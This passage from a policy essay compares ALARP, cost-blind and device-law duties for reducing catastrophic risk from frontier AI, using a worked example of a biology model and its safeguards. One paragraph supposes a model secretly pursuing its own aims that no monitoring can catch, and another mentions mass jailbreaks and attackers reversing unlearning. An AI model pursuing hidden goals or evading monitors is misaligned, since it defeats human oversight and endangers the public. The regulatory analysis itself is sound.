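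Such an estimate would be hard to disprove. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains that the absolute risk from a model is difficult to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little evidence. The size of the harm is also uncertain. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, point out that even the worst bridge collapse will not kill a billion people, so engineers can estimate the limits of failure. Frontier AI has no such agreed limit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that companies can exploit the uncertainty to produce the estimates they want, "with an added veneer of plausibility".

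Developers have the opposite incentive when they estimate benefits. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, predicts that they will argue that the benefits of AI far outweigh even large-scale risks, while their lawyers argue that harm is impossible to predict. It is right to distrust that combination, because a company that can't foresee what its model will do has no better basis for forecasting scientific breakthroughs.

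The developer also bears little of the harm. If the company in the example has $20 billion of assets, it can lose no more than that, even though the catastrophe would do far more harm to everyone else. For its shareholders, filter A prevents an expected loss of $10 million a year, which just covers its cost, while monitoring B prevents a loss of $5 million and costs $100 million. ALARP formally corrects this by counting the harm to everybody, but the company still makes the first estimate.

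Ziosi and colleagues conclude that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions with high uncertainty, and that it is hard to apply to effects on public goods and to harms that can't be quantified. A cost-blind duty avoids many of these problems because the developer needs to know only whether a safeguard reduces the risk, not by how much.

The developer can no longer object to the price of C, but it could still claim that a second monitoring system would catch nothing the first one misses. Evaluators can at least test that claim, for example by running 1,000 simulated attacks past both systems and recording which attacks each one catches. They have no comparable test for a claim that the yearly chance of a pandemic is 1 in 50,000.

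### The case for weighing cost

Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested ALARP in 2023 as a "third way" between the Commission's and Parliament's wording for the AI Act. They were writing about high-risk AI systems, but most of their reasons also apply to frontier models.

One reason is that ALARP gives developers a stopping point. After C, the company in the example could build a third monitoring system, then a fourth, and a cost-blind duty would require each one that caught anything. The money might save more lives elsewhere. For example, spending $500 million a year on detecting outbreaks early would limit the harm from any virus, natural or engineered. ALARP wouldn't require the company to fund that, but it also wouldn't require the company to spend the money on C.

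Another reason is openness. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that reasonableness allows "principled, transparent" judgements, whereas companies under a strict duty set arbitrary limits. Under ALARP, the company would have to state that it rejected C because C costs $500 million and prevents only $5 million of expected harm. A regulator could then challenge both figures. Under a cost-blind duty, the company would have the same reason as a device maker to keep that calculation out of the safety file. Openness helps only if reviewers can also see the evidence behind the figures.

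They also argue that ALARP can give more weight to severe risks. They write that some people use an exponential scale for disproportion, so that a duty-holder must spend more per unit of risk removed as the risk grows. They think this suits AI because of its "fat tail" of unlikely but very grave harms. In the example, though, the disproportion factor would have to reach 100 before ALARP required C at $100 billion of harm, and HSE's rules of thumb go up to only about 10. A regulator would therefore have to set a much steeper scale for AI, since a developer is unlikely to choose one for itself.

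They accept that doubtful cases should be decided in favour of precaution, which could matter as much as the factor. Suppose experts put the initial chance of catastrophe anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. ALARP with a factor of 10 requires only filter A at the lower figure, but A, B and C at the higher one, because C then prevents $50 million of expected harm a year and the spending limit rises to exactly its cost. A rule that developers must use the most pessimistic credible estimate would make ALARP as demanding as the device formula, at least in this case.

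A cost-balanced duty also becomes stricter as safeguards get cheaper. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal structure for AI agents, notes that a cost-efficient tool that outperforms humans is no longer optional where a duty depends on what is reasonably practicable. If the price of C fell to $50 million, ALARP would require it without any change in the law. Developers could respond by putting little effort into making C cheaper.

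In the EU, the principle of proportionality prevents regulators from ignoring cost entirely, even under a strict duty. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that the burden of a measure must not clearly outweigh its benefit. Several of them work at the Commission's AI Office, although they write in a personal capacity. If the AI Office ordered the company to install C, the company could argue that the $500 million cost clearly outweighs the $5 million benefit. This test resembles gross disproportion, and the law gives regulators some discretion in applying it to complex technical questions.

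Mougan and colleagues discuss model testing rather than safeguards. To reconcile proportionality with the precautionary principle, they suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones when results are inconclusive or worrying, until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate. They would also judge the burden by the provider's size and capacity, which British regulators refuse to do for safety measures. This might lead to stricter demands for frontier AI, because its developers include some of the world's richest companies.

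### ALARP in recent research

Safety engineers have begun to recommend ALARP for frontier AI, though not always for good reasons. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss safety cases, structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. They observe that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears infinite and ordinary risk assessment no longer works. They think ALARP eases this problem because it lets whoever owns the risk deploy the model once further reduction would be grossly disproportionate.

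That can't be right if the harm is infinite, because any reduction in the chance of an infinite loss is worth an infinite amount, and no finite cost could be disproportionate to it. ALARP would then require every safeguard, including D, and finally withdrawing the model. ALARP permits deployment only after somebody has put a finite value on the catastrophe, which is the difficult part. The idea of a "risk owner" is also awkward here, because the developer would accept a risk that the whole world bears.

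Feakins and colleagues are more convincing on timing. They argue that a safety case should run from the start of development until the system is retired, and they criticise existing frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. This matters for ALARP because the cost of a safeguard depends on when a developer considers it. Removing dangerous biology from the training data might cost $20 million before training. After training, the developer would have to train a new model, perhaps for $2 billion, and could call that cost grossly disproportionate. A regulator should refuse to count a cost that the developer created by waiting. Mougan and colleagues make a similar point about testing, saying that the weight of a burden depends partly on how far it is self-inflicted.

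ALARP calculations can work well where data exist. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest et al., 2025), co-written by HSE staff, examines whether a neural network could replace the human inspectors who check X-ray images of welds. On 246 test images, the network passed 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 porous ones as sound. The paper combines these error rates with the costs of repairs, failures and human inspection, which it puts at £350 an image, to compare human inspection, full automation and a hybrid in which a person checks the welds that the network flags for serious damage. If porosity were the only defect, the hybrid would be best as long as more than 82.4% of the welds were sound.

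Nobody can build such a table for engineered pandemics, because there is no set of past cases on which to measure the errors. The weld example also weakens the British test, despite the paper's title. In the example, the best method is the one with the lowest expected cost, so a pound spent on inspection counts as much as a pound of damage, without the bias toward safety that "gross" disproportion adds. A law that adopted ALARP for AI would need to state that bias explicitly, or developers could easily weigh the two equally.

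Ziosi and colleagues list ALARP among the established tests of acceptable risk, and they criticise cost-benefit analysis. ALARP's defenders could reply that British inspectors seldom rely on such analysis and look to good practice instead. But frontier AI has little settled practice and, according to Feakins and colleagues, lacks the standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. Developers would therefore often have to calculate costs and benefits explicitly, where their estimates are weakest.

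Ziosi and colleagues mention robust decision making as one alternative. Climate planners use it to test each option against many plausible futures instead of a single best estimate. In the example, filter A is worth its cost whenever the initial chance is above 1 in 5,000, but C only when it is above 1 in 10. A regulator that didn't trust anyone's probabilities could still be fairly confident about requiring A.

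Koessler and colleagues report complaints from other industries that ALARP is vague, encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. The charge of vagueness is fair, because the company in the example has to pay for B at a factor of 10 but not at a factor of 3, and British law doesn't settle which to use. The other two complaints apply more strongly to cost-blind duties, which require this company to adopt C as well as everything ALARP requires.

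Existing safety cases would also need another argument to show compliance with ALARP. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes two risk-based arguments, in which a developer claims either that the residual risk is within tolerable bounds or that it followed a safety framework that keeps risks acceptable. Neither shows that the developer took every reasonable precaution. If the tolerable limit were 1 in 500, the developer could make the first argument without installing even filter A. An ALARP case would have to list the measures the developer rejected and explain why. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and Paterson, 2025) keeps "risk proportionality" as a norm for all AI systems, including frontier models, so such a list would fit its approach.

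### When no safeguard works

A duty to do what is feasible requires very little when nothing effective is feasible. Suppose another model has a 1 in 50 yearly chance of pursuing its own hidden aims and causing a catastrophe, and no known training method or monitoring system lowers that chance. Its developer has no measure to take and so satisfies the duty immediately, while the developer of the biology model, whose risk is twenty times smaller, has to pay for several safeguards. ALARP and the device formula's duty to reduce risk also require very little when no effective measure exists.

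Not releasing a model is always technically feasible. If that counts as a measure, the duty bans every model that carries any risk. Advocate General Mengozzi's test raised the same problem for employers, who could stop work.

Many current safeguards are weak, so the problem is not purely hypothetical. Ziosi and colleagues describe a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. They also report that "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous abilities from a trained model, works in most situations but can be reversed by attackers. Filtering the training data seems more promising for complex scientific knowledge than for simple tendencies such as toxic language. A developer that had tried all these methods could truthfully say it had done what was feasible, even though its model might still help a determined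 attacker.

A feasibility duty can even discourage research into safeguards, because nobody can accuse the company of leaving out C if it never develops C. A regulator could partly correct this by basing feasibility on what any developer has achieved, but that wouldn't help if all the leading companies neglected the same problem.

### When the people at risk do not benefit

A benefit-risk test fits frontier AI less well than medicine. Users and shareholders receive much of the benefit, but a virus engineered with AI could also kill people who don't use AI.

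Suppose the biology model is worth $50 billion a year to its users and owners. It would pass a simple comparison of total benefits and total risks even with a 1 in 10 yearly chance of the $100 billion catastrophe, because the expected harm would be $10 billion a year. A patient might reasonably accept a dangerous operation on those terms, because the patient can benefit from it and is free to refuse. But the virus could also harm a farmer who gets nothing from the model and had no chance to refuse the risk.

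Some benefits spread widely. Biology research, for example, could produce a vaccine that saves the farmer's life. But the test adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are, so the profits of a few people can outweigh a danger to everybody else.

EU device law avoids the problem for products without a medical purpose by capping their risk. Other safety rules set stricter risk limits for particular groups. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American oil and gas facilities, which have to meet such limits for vulnerable people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

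ALARP deals with the mismatch somewhat better, because it requires the company that creates the risk to spend more on reducing it than the reduction is worth. But it also lets the company stop while outsiders are still in danger, and it doesn't require their consent.

### Why each formula needs a ceiling

Each formula can let the company stop reducing risk while the danger is still very high. In the example, ALARP leaves a chance of catastrophe two and a half times the ceiling, and the device formula leaves one twice as high as the ceiling. Even the literal feasibility duty meets the ceiling only because the four measures happen to be effective enough. If monitoring B removed a quarter of the risk instead of half, the four together would leave a chance of about 1 in 6,700, which is above the ceiling.

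Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept this for their own proposal, because they think it is "no good" to use a system whose risk remains intolerable relative to its benefits, however much its provider has reduced it. Koessler and colleagues report that many other industries combine ALARP with an upper limit on risk, as British regulators do. With such a limit, cost affects what a company must do about a tolerable risk but doesn't determine which risks are tolerable.

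A risk ceiling can be very expensive. In the example, the company must give up $20 billion of research a year to lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. Cost-benefit analysis would justify that only if the catastrophe would do $200 trillion of harm, more than the world produces in a year. Somebody who values the harm at $100 billion will find the ceiling absurd. The best defence of the ceiling is that the valuation may be badly wrong and the people at risk never agreed to it. But whoever sets a ceiling should at least work out what it implies, because a needlessly low one could block research that saves more lives than it endangers.

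Existing limits give little guidance on how low the probability of a catastrophe should be. The British limit for members of the public, a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, applies to each individual's risk. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a virus that kills 20,000 of the world's 8 billion people adds only about 1 in 400 million to the average person's yearly risk, far below the level that regulators call broadly acceptable.

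Regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once, and these limits vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues reports that Britain treats a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. The Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion.

What the ceiling covers matters as much as the number. If ten companies each run a model at exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 1 in 1,000 a year. A company could also split its risk into biological, chemical and cyber attacks and stay under the ceiling for each while exceeding it in total. American space regulators avoided the second problem by replacing separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast with one limit of 100 in a million for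 all three. A ceiling for AI might likewise have to cover all of a developer's catastrophic risks together and allow for the number of developers.

Support for limits of this kind is growing. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* calls for strict thresholds for advanced AI, like those for other high-risk technologies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces current efforts to the 2024 Seoul summit, where 16 developers promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk. Most have defined their thresholds by capabilities, which are easier to test than the probability of a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates are too unreliable for risk thresholds to determine decisions. For now, they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and inform decisions.

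A ceiling therefore doesn't protect against a biased estimate. If the company puts the initial chance at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, it meets the ceiling with no safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out the safety margins that would allow for such errors. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors to estimate separate steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and having regulators check the results.

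The reduction duty still matters below the ceiling for the same reason. On the company's optimistic estimate, ALARP would still require filter A, and the device formula would require A, B and C. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, filter A would reduce it to 1 in 2,000 and the three measures together to 1 in 5,000, even though the company believed it already met the ceiling without them.
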